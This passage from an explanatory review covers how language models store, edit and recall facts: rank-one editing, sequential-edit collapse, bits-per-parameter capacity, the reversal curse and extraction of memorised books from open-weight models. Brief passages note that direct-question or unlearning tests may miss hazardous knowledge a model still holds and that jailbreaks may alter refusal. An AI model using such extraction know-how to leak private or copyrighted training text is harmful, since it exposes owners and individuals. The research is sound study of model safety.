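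In both methods, C discourages changes to other facts without ruling them out. *AlphaEdit* (2024) restricts the edit to the null space of the keys that it is meant to protect, which consists of the directions those keys do not use. If K₀ contains the protected keys and P is a projection for which PK₀ = 0, then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

and the outputs for these keys stay exactly the same. Suppose that all protected keys in the example have the form (x, 0). The edit may then change only the second column of W, by (−2, 2). Merkel's key still produces (1, 3), while the other politician's output stays at exactly (2, 0).

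Real keys use almost every direction at least slightly. As Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *EvoEdit*, editors therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys use it less than a threshold amount. The protection is approximate and covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample, which might be, for instance, 100,000 facts from Wikipedia.

### How researchers score an edit

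Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. The paraphrase score, also called generalisation, repeats the test with other wordings. Specificity, or locality, measures whether answers about other subjects stay as they were. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues report all three after inserting 10,000 real-world facts into GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
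|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT, all facts together | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Specificity here is accuracy on unrelated facts. The unedited model already got most of them wrong, so MEMIT's 26.6% is close to the best one could expect. ROME works almost perfectly on single facts, but here it left the model worse than before.

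A good specificity score covers only the questions in the test. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects that these questions miss by adding random noise to the input vectors of prompts about the edited facts. They gave the edited and unedited models the same noisy input and compared their final internal vectors on a scale where 100 means no difference in direction. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 99.6% and a specificity of 70.1% (78.7% for the unedited model), but it scored only 67.7 on this scale. The noisy inputs correspond to no actual text, so a shift there need not produce a wrong answer. But similarity was only 75.6 even on ordinary prompts related to the edited facts. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose penalising such shifts while the editor searches for the new value, and report better preservation without reducing efficacy.

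### Implied facts and questions with several steps

If an edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. They also test edited models on multi-hop questions, which combine two or more facts. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that edited models generally fail at both. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of this failure comes from the tests.

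The usual test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is", and checks the next words. The model has to combine the tower's location with that country's capital without writing out any intermediate steps. The new answer to the original prompt does not determine the answer here, because many different changes to the weights produce that same new answer but lead to different completions of this sentence.

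Ye and colleagues prompted edited chat models normally with multi-hop questions and let them answer at length. Another language model judged how well each answer agreed with the inserted fact, and human ratings closely matched its scores. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, with questions about a different property of the edited subject. It gives the share of cases in which the edited model favoured the inserted answer, which is wrong for these questions.

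| Model | Multi-hop score, unedited | After ROME | After MEMIT | Inserted answer intrudes after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 72.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 | 70.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 | 75.3% |

For Qwen with ROME, 56.7% of the answers got the top mark and 24.2% got zero, so the model mostly either used the new fact fully or ignored it. In 81.3% of the correct answers, it worked through the steps in order. For example, it could write that the tower is in Rome and then recall, from unedited knowledge, that Rome is in Italy. The edit had changed a single association, and the model used its general ability to reason in text to work out what followed from it. Thinking similarly helped the models in Calderon and colleagues' study recall stored facts.

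The last column shows the weakness of the rank-one formula in practice. MEMIT ties the new answer to the subject much more than to the combination of subject and relation. When Ye and colleagues kept the relation and changed the subject, intrusions were much rarer, at 18–21%. Even unedited models favoured the wrong answer in 10–16% of these cases.

Some of this overfitting occurs because most editors, by default, search for the new value with a step size of 0.5, which produces vectors of abnormal length. Reducing the step size to 0.01 brought the vectors back into the usual range. In Llama, this change alone gave better results on every measure than MEMIT-LTI, which adds several constraints to prevent overfitting. Because failures on implied facts depend on the editor's settings and the format of the question, they are poor evidence of how the model stored the original fact.

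### Decay under long sequences of edits

A developer who wants to keep a model up to date has to edit it repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested sequential edits on GPT-J. With both ROME and MEMIT, edits increasingly affected other facts, and eventually the model failed abruptly. The model lost almost three times as many earlier edits with ROME as with MEMIT.

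Newer methods last longer but still fail. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. The model lost the inserted facts and much of its ability to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, a task unrelated to the edits. When the researchers inserted all 10,000 facts in one batch, the model continued to work. The damage must therefore come from making the changes one by one, not from a lack of room for new facts.

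Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, trace the collapse to growth in the edited matrix. In the simple version of the update, which ignores C, the squared size of the matrix after edit n is

$$\lVert W_n\rVert^2=\lVert W_{n-1}\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v_n^{\text{new}}\rVert^2-\lVert v_n^{\text{old}}\rVert^2}{\lVert k_n\rVert^2}$$

The matrix grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the worked example both values have the same length, so this version of the edit would leave the size of W unchanged. In real sequences, a larger matrix leads the editor to find longer new values, which enlarge the matrix further, so it grows roughly exponentially.

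They rescale each new value to the typical length for edits of the original model. Averaged over their long tests, this raised editing success from 51.9% to 89.3%. The 51.9% overstates how well the older methods work. On CounterFact, a widely used set of false facts for testing edits, the standard score counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a broken model can get about half of the cases right. After many MEMIT edits, Llama 3 scored 51.0% on CounterFact but under 1% on a test that required it to produce the answer. The collapse also depends on the model. On the stricter test, AlphaEdit fell to 22.3% in Llama 3 but still reached 97.3% in Qwen2.5.

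Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a different solution, an algorithm that keeps a running summary of all the keys edited so far and computes, at each step, the weights that editing all these facts in a single batch would have produced. After 10,000 separate edits to Qwen3 8B, 91.3% of the inserted facts were still in place. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. The edits were imprecise, however. On CounterFact, the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts in only 49.0% of cases, and the locality score was 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

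The two accounts of the collapse seem to disagree about how fast the weights grow. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that growth is at most linear for methods that ignore earlier edits, and at most logarithmic for those that take them into account. Their proof assumes a fixed limit on the length of the gaps between old and new values, but they acknowledge that this limit can rise as the weights grow. The feedback described by Liu, Zhu and colleagues would make it rise.

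AlphaEdit computes its projection once, before the first edit, so the projection does not protect facts added later. EvoEdit, by Lyu and colleagues, updates the projection after each edit by removing the directions that the new fact uses. This gives more stable results over as many as 10,000 edits, but each edit leaves fewer free directions for the next.

### Does it help to know where the fact is?

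"Locate-then-edit" methods such as ROME and MEMIT use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer where tracing gives the strongest result for that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly.

For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored clean feed-forward activations around that layer. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and computed a rewrite score:

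$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{P_{\text{after}}-P_{\text{before}}}{1-P_{\text{before}}}$$

P is the probability of the false answer, so a score of 1 means the edit raised P by the largest possible amount. They repeated this at nine of the model's 28 layers.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no correlation. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the layer alone.

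There is a reason to be careful with this first result. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation among facts for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, chosen to bring editing closer to tracing:

- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give the answer it produced when noise hid the subject.
- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the correct answer.
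- **Fact amplification** raises it.
- **Fact forcing** makes the model give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject, which is almost the same situation as in causal tracing.

They combined these tasks and the original one with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, leaving much more unexplained than before, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Its clearest contribution was about 3 points on the fact-forcing task, where the input contained the same noise as in tracing. Even there, always editing the same early or middle layer worked better than choosing a layer from each fact's tracing result. Results were similar with other datasets, other measures of success, GPT-2 XL and another localisation method.

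The ROME formula helps explain this because it doesn't depend on where the original fact is stored. The editor finds v\* by running the rest of the model, so v\* compensates for whatever the other layers contribute in favour of "German". An edit will work at any layer that has a distinctive key for Merkel, if later layers respond to that layer's output. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten others, and that many layers could store a given fact although only some do. Hochman and colleagues later found redundant paths, which is compatible with this.

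A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, but it is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit. Causal tracing still has some use, because averaged over many facts it pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Hase and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters on short factual prompts, and they note that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

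### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues went further in narrowing the location, proposing that small groups of feed-forward neurons express particular facts. As evidence, they showed that amplifying or suppressing these neurons strengthened or weakened the model's expression of the fact. Hase and colleagues point out that such experiments do not show whether the change requires the chosen component or could also have been made elsewhere.

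Niu and colleagues criticised the thesis more broadly in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024). They used the same editing methods to change how models handle grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun. They concluded that feed-forward weights store complex patterns which do not amount to knowledge. If a method can change both grammatical agreement and a model's answer about Merkel's mother tongue, changing that answer does not show that the method found a fact about her, since it may have found an association between words.

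Editing can be useful even if this criticism is right. A developer who wants to correct an outdated answer can measure whether the correction holds, whether it survives rewording and whether other answers have changed, without a theory of storage. The objection to the word "knowledge" also matters little for security. If a model's weights allow it to produce correct instructions for a toxin, they are dangerous whatever one calls the patterns in them. But the criticism does weaken the hope of finding a small group of neurons that contains only those instructions.

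### Facts compared with other kinds of learning

Nearly all of this work concerns facts with a subject, a relation and an answer. Refusal is different because the model has to recognise a type of request and respond to it in a certain way. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) compared five kinds of learning: new facts, new words, cause-and-effect rules, procedures, and "behavioural policies", which are rules to respond in a given way when a condition holds.

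They left the weights of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained small additional matrices, a technique called LoRA, in the early, middle or late layers, or in all of them. Each kind of learning had 25 items, with eight or ten training examples per item. They then measured whether the model had learned each item, whether it could apply the item in new contexts (transfer), and whether it avoided applying the item where it did not belong (boundedness).

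For facts, training only the early layers worked poorly, with 32.4% learned and 20.4% transfer. Training only the late layers did better, at 52.1% and 63.1%, and training all layers did best, at 89.6% and 82.0%. The advantage of late layers fits the grafting experiments of Nief and colleagues, in which late feed-forward layers were important for facts learned in fine-tuning. But ROME and MEMIT edit early and middle layers, so even for facts, the best place for a change depends on the method.

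For policies, training only the late layers taught the model the required response almost as well as training all layers (93.1% compared with 94.0%). But a model trained in the middle layers was 21.6 percentage points better than one trained in the late layers at withholding the response when the condition did not hold. Ramnauth and Scassellati infer that learning what to do and learning when to do it are partly separable. The advantage of middle over late layers appeared in all five model families they tested, as did an advantage of late over early layers for the transfer of facts.

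The exact patterns varied considerably, and differences between models accounted for more of the variation in the overall profiles (34.2%) than the kind of learning did (25.0%). Ramnauth and Scassellati trained every model on the number of examples that suited Llama, which may have put some of the others at a disadvantage. They also warn against treating their results as a map of separate modules because, much as Hase and colleagues argue, the layers where training works best need not be the layers where the model already stores something similar.

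These policies were artificial rules learned from a handful of examples, so the study cannot show which layers produce refusal in a safety-trained chat model. It does give a reason not to assume that refusal follows the same pattern as facts. A jailbreak could also change whether the model refuses without affecting its ability to refuse, and experiments on facts alone would not reveal the difference.

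## Training on synthetic facts: how much is stored and when it can be recalled

Tracing and editing both start from facts that a model already gets right, so they do not show how many facts a model can store, or what happens to facts that were in its training text but that it gets wrong. These questions are hard to answer with an ordinary model because outsiders rarely know what its training text contained. The model may answer correctly because that text included a nearly identical question, or incorrectly because the fact never appeared there. To know exactly what the training text contains, researchers train models on invented biographies or random strings.

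Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created the biographies that much of this work uses. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program turned each attribute into a sentence, choosing from about 50 templates. The values are random, except for the city of work, which follows from the employer. A model therefore can't infer somebody's university from their birthday. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) explains that this separates recalling a fact from inferring it.

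### How many bits fit into a parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of this material a model can store. They count in bits. Picking one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. For a whole person, one multiplies the numbers of possible genders, birth dates, birth cities, universities, fields and employers:

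$$\log_2(2\times 67{,}200\times 200\times 300\times 100\times 263)\approx 47.6\text{ bits}$$

A model may know only part of this, or be unsure. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore compute the stored information from the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. The number of bits per parameter is

$$R=\frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}}+N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

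where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The average losses are p₁ for a name and p₂ for all the attributes that belong to it. If the model gives the right attributes with certainty, p₂ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. If it guesses at random, e^{p₂} equals S₀ and the attributes count for nothing.

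For 10 million people, storing which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds log₂ 16 = 4 bits per person. This brings the total to 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits overall.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained versions of GPT-2 with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the facts about the 10 million people would take about 258 million parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

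Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, although after 100 exposures they stored at least a third less than complete models. Attention weights can therefore store facts, as the work on recall had already suggested. The experiment does not show how a complete model divides facts between its attention and feed-forward layers.

Useless text had a larger effect. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the model's capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage, like a domain name on a web page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model may therefore store very little about a subject that appears rarely in its training data and is surrounded by a lot of useless text.

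### Random strings and an 8-billion-parameter model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no pattern at all. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the N strings with the help of the trained model's probabilities p. The saving is the memorised information:

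$$M=704\,N-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(-\log_2 p(x_i)\bigr)$$

If the model gives a 704-bit string a probability of 1/16, encoding the string with the model takes 4 bits, so the model has memorised the other 700. As Morris and colleagues added more strings, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at a ceiling roughly proportional to the size of the model. The ceiling averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, which they summarise as about 3.6. They treat this as a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best possible weights.

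The two figures differ partly because the one for random strings includes every token, while the one for biographies includes only names and attribute values, even though the model must also use some of its weights for the sentence templates and the list of universities. The amount of training also differs, and the drop from 2 bits to 1 shows how much that can matter. Morris and colleagues attribute the lower estimate to quantisation (rounding the weights), but Allen-Zhu and Li computed it from the loss and tested rounding separately.

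*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2–4 bits per parameter. This range does not hold for every task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment in which models memorised random labels.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the arithmetic is as follows:

| | At 2 bits per parameter | At 3.6 bits per parameter |
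|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 16 billion bits | 28.8 billion bits |
| In gigabytes | 2 | 3.6 |
| Share of the space taken up by 16-bit weights (16 GB) | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Capacity per token after training on 15 trillion tokens | 0.0011 bits | 0.0019 bits |

The lower figure is enough to store the attributes of 336 million invented people. But the last row shows that the model can't have memorised more than a tiny part of its training text word for word.

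Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge in 20.5 billion words, or less than 0.7 bits per word. If a technical handbook of 100,000 words has a similar density, it contains under 70,000 bits, which 35,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Lack of space is therefore unlikely to keep dangerous knowledge out of a large model. How often the training text repeats that knowledge probably matters more. Applying either capacity figure to the 8-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation, since that model is 16 times the size of the largest one behind the 2-bit figure and 400 times the size of the largest one behind the 3.6-bit figure.

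### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

The capacity formula counts a fact as stored if the model predicts it within the biography, whether or not the model can answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li had tested question answering in 2023 by training a model on all the biographies, fine-tuning it on questions and answers about half of the people, and asking it about the other half.

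In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the sentences always came in the same order. Given the preceding text, the model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions. A larger model and up to 1,350 passes over the data did not solve the problem. More varied biographies did:

| Training text about each person | Questions answered correctly |
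|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order of sentences | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's activations. After the model was trained on the fixed biographies, a probe could identify a person's employer only about 2% of the time from earlier positions in the text, but almost 100% of the time from the position just before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything that came before it, as in "born on this date and studied at this university, so works at this company". A question supplies only the person's name, so most of that context is missing. The model did better on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and answered 33%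 of those questions correctly.

After a model was trained on varied and shuffled biographies, probes could read all six of a person's attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text. This resembles the enrichment step in recall. Varied text about some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography each. Ordinary training data describes well-known people in many ways, which may help models recall facts about obscure ones.

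In the capacity experiments, models trained on the biographies written in only one wording still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter, so how much a model stores is a poor guide to how much it can recall. "Inaccessible" here means that the model can't produce the fact when asked a question, but someone who has the first half of a biography can still get it to supply the employer.

### Learning facts and questions together

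The order of training matters too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each biography was written in only one wording. They compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. This result required a training set in which 80% of the entries were questions.

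In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning three existing models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented people. In two-stage training, the model learned the biographies first and then questions about some of the people, while in mixed training it saw both together. In a shorter version of the study, Llama 3.2 answered 35.9% of the questions about the remaining people after two-stage training and 74.7% after mixed training. Both trained models still completed at least 97% of the biographical facts. After two-stage training, accuracy on the questions was 78.9% for the birth date, which came first in the biography, and 16.4% for the employer, which came fifth.

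Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the vectors the model computes just before it retrieves a fact, one from the biography and one from the question. For a person's job, the two vectors were similar enough for recall to succeed in 76% of pairs after mixed training, but in only 20% after two-stage training. A probe trained on questions could also recover many facts from the biography vectors that it could not recover from the question vectors.

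The second result is weaker than causal evidence, which is what the paper calls it, because the test only compares what a probe reads from two vectors. A causal test would swap the vectors and check whether the answer changes. The dimensions used in the first comparison were also chosen partly to bring out differences in cases where recall failed, so some of the contrast follows from the method.

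In the shorter version, they also gave the two-stage model only the biography's sentence about the person's job. The probe's accuracy was within ten percentage points of its low accuracy on the question. The main obstacle was therefore the missing preceding text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, rather than the question format.

### The reversal failure

A model trained on many wordings of a fact may still fail to recall it in reverse if every wording puts the same part first. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The model produced the right name from the description in 96.7% of cases, but the right description from the name in 0.1%. For facts that put the name first, it produced the right description from the name in 50.0% of cases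 but never the right name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

To test for the reversal curse, researchers train a model on text stating that A stands in relation R to B, then ask it for A, given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse. For example, the inverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", which also changes "mother" to "son".

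Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they took the resulting pairs and asked for the parent's child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. They noted that this result could be confounded because developers may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, leading it to decline some questions. They therefore tested Llama models without this training, which were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

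A model can easily reverse a fact stated in its prompt, so it has the necessary logic. The problem seems to lie in what ordinary training stores. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods that improve reversal and found that they work only if the model has to predict the entity it would otherwise read. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A conventionally trained model probably has a link from Tom Cruise to his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but none from her to him. Someone could still identify her son by asking the model for the mothers of many actors until her name came up.

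The reversal curse is not inherent in language models. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved models' performance by training them on both normal and reversed text, keeping names intact. They argue that the problem persists in large models because some words are much rarer than others, so many facts appear too rarely to be seen in both orders.

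### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and that thinking before answering reduced these failures. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated how thinking helps with simple factual questions, which need no chain of reasoning. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B, which let users switch thinking on and off without changing the weights.

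For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers and estimated the probability that at least one of k answers was correct. Thinking raised this probability for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it when k was large. Thinking therefore let the models reach answers that they would almost never have produced without it, even over many attempts. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones.

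One possible reason is that each additional token lets the model do more computation before it answers. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original thinking. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase once helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into thinking mode. Very long filler was counterproductive.

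Elsewhere in the paper, ordinary thinking reaches 27.9% and 56.9% accuracy. If these figures are comparable, filler accounts for most of the improvement in a single attempt, but it never matched ordinary thinking over many attempts.

The content of the thinking must therefore matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. This worked considerably better than filler of similar length, an effect they call factual priming. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, for example, the model gave a wrong name without thinking but the right one after reading a list of the first nine. However, they removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer itself may sometimes have remained in the list.

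False facts had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap may arise because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

### Wrong answers and refusals

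A model that answers a question wrongly may answer correctly when it is given the fact's original context, asked in the other direction or allowed to reason first. A developer who checks for hazardous knowledge with direct questions alone may therefore underestimate what the model has stored. Tests of unlearning have the same problem, since a model may still store a fact that it can no longer recall in the usual way.

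These experiments do not explain refusals. Apart from possible cases in the GPT-4 test, the models tried to answer and failed, whereas a safety-trained model may refuse even when it could easily recall the answer. When a model can't retrieve an invented person's employer, its failure is not a refusal that a jailbreak could remove.

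## Verbatim memorisation and the leakage of training text

A model trained on an invented biography may recite it word for word yet fail to answer questions about it. With real training data, recitation can expose personal details, passwords or copyrighted books. Researchers have measured it in models whose weights they can inspect and in commercial chat systems, and have tried to identify which parts of a model it depends on.

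### Definitions and measures

The standard test for discoverable memorisation splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix. The passage counts as memorised if the model, given the prefix, reproduces the suffix exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Researchers usually make the prefix and suffix 50 tokens each, or about 38 words. Studies of Pythia, a family of models with public training data, mostly use 32 tokens for each.

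This test measures storage better than it measures leakage, because it gives the model the real beginning of the passage. Extractable memorisation is the better measure of leakage, because it requires a prompt that someone could find without the training data. The terms are easy to confuse because the Pythia studies call a passage "32-extractable" when the model completes it from a real 32-token prefix, which is a test of discoverable memorisation.

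Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, whereas deployed models often sample from their probabilities and can continue the same prompt in different ways. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore use the probability that the model produces the exact suffix of a passage z:

$$p_z=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j}P(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

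Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to each of 49 tokens in a 50-token suffix. It assigns 0.40 to the remaining token and 0.45 to a different token in that position. Greedy decoding always picks the wrong token there, so the passage does not count as memorised. Sampling produces the whole suffix in about one attempt in four (0.99⁴⁹ × 0.40 ≈ 0.24). Researchers can calculate this probability without generating text, by running the model once on the full passage and reading off the probability of each actual token.

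*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that greedy decoding recovered 7.24% of the tested passages of *The Great Gatsby* from the largest Llama 2 model, while the probability-based test counted 20.91%.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p_z is at least 0.1%, which means it would take no more than about 1,000 attempts on average to produce it. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a 50-token suffix reaches 0.1% only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87%. To check for false alarms, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. In one novel, no passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

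Whether a single passage counts as memorised can still depend on small technical details, because under the strict definition one changed token is enough to disqualify it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as 32-extractable from the same Pythia models. Only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

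### Early findings on size, repetition and context

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised training examples from GPT-2. They and others then studied what makes memorisation more likely. According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, the amount of memorised text grows roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount. It also grows with the length of the prefix given to the model, since a longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations.

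Repetition in the training data increases memorisation particularly strongly. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on the original data produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Kandpal and colleagues found in the same year that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models seldom memorise passages with few copies.

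These figures are averages over large samples of text, and companies defending copyright cases have pointed to low averages when describing memorisation as a rare "bug". A limit of a few bits per parameter prevents a model from memorising most of its training text, but it leaves plenty of capacity to memorise particular books.

### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation book by book. They tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half the books at random and the other half by hand, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

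For each book, they moved a window of 100 tokens through the text in steps of ten characters, using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the rest as the suffix. They then calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold τ:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\text{characters inside some suffix with }p_z\ge\tau}{\text{characters in the book}}$$

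The table compares the first *Harry Potter* novel with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, τ = 1% | *Harry Potter*, τ = 10% | *Harry Potter*, τ = 50% | *Sandman Slim*, τ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
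| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, but it had memorised *Harry Potter* and Orwell's *1984* almost completely. For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2% even at the lowest threshold, 0.1%.

The older findings on size and context hold only loosely for individual books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised slightly less of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% threshold than Pythia 12B, a much smaller model. At the lowest threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1%, compared with 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, both similar in size. Newer Llama models had typically memorised more than older ones of about the same size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to choices in training, though the developers of some of these models have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

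Lengthening the prefix from 50 to 800 tokens raised the coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. A low score with a short prefix can therefore greatly underestimate how much text the model has stored. But for most books the gains levelled off, and some sections could not be extracted with any prefix length tested.

The coverage test supplies a new piece of the real text for every window, so high coverage does not mean that anyone could get the whole book out of the model. In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, with a little help at the ends of chapters. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and follows the most probable ones. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992,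 where 1 is a perfect match. The method would not work for most of the other books they tested.

### Commercial chat models

All the models in that study only continue text. A chat model has had further training to answer as an assistant, so it may respond to the opening of a novel by discussing it. The standard test therefore works poorly on chat models, even if the text is still in their weights.

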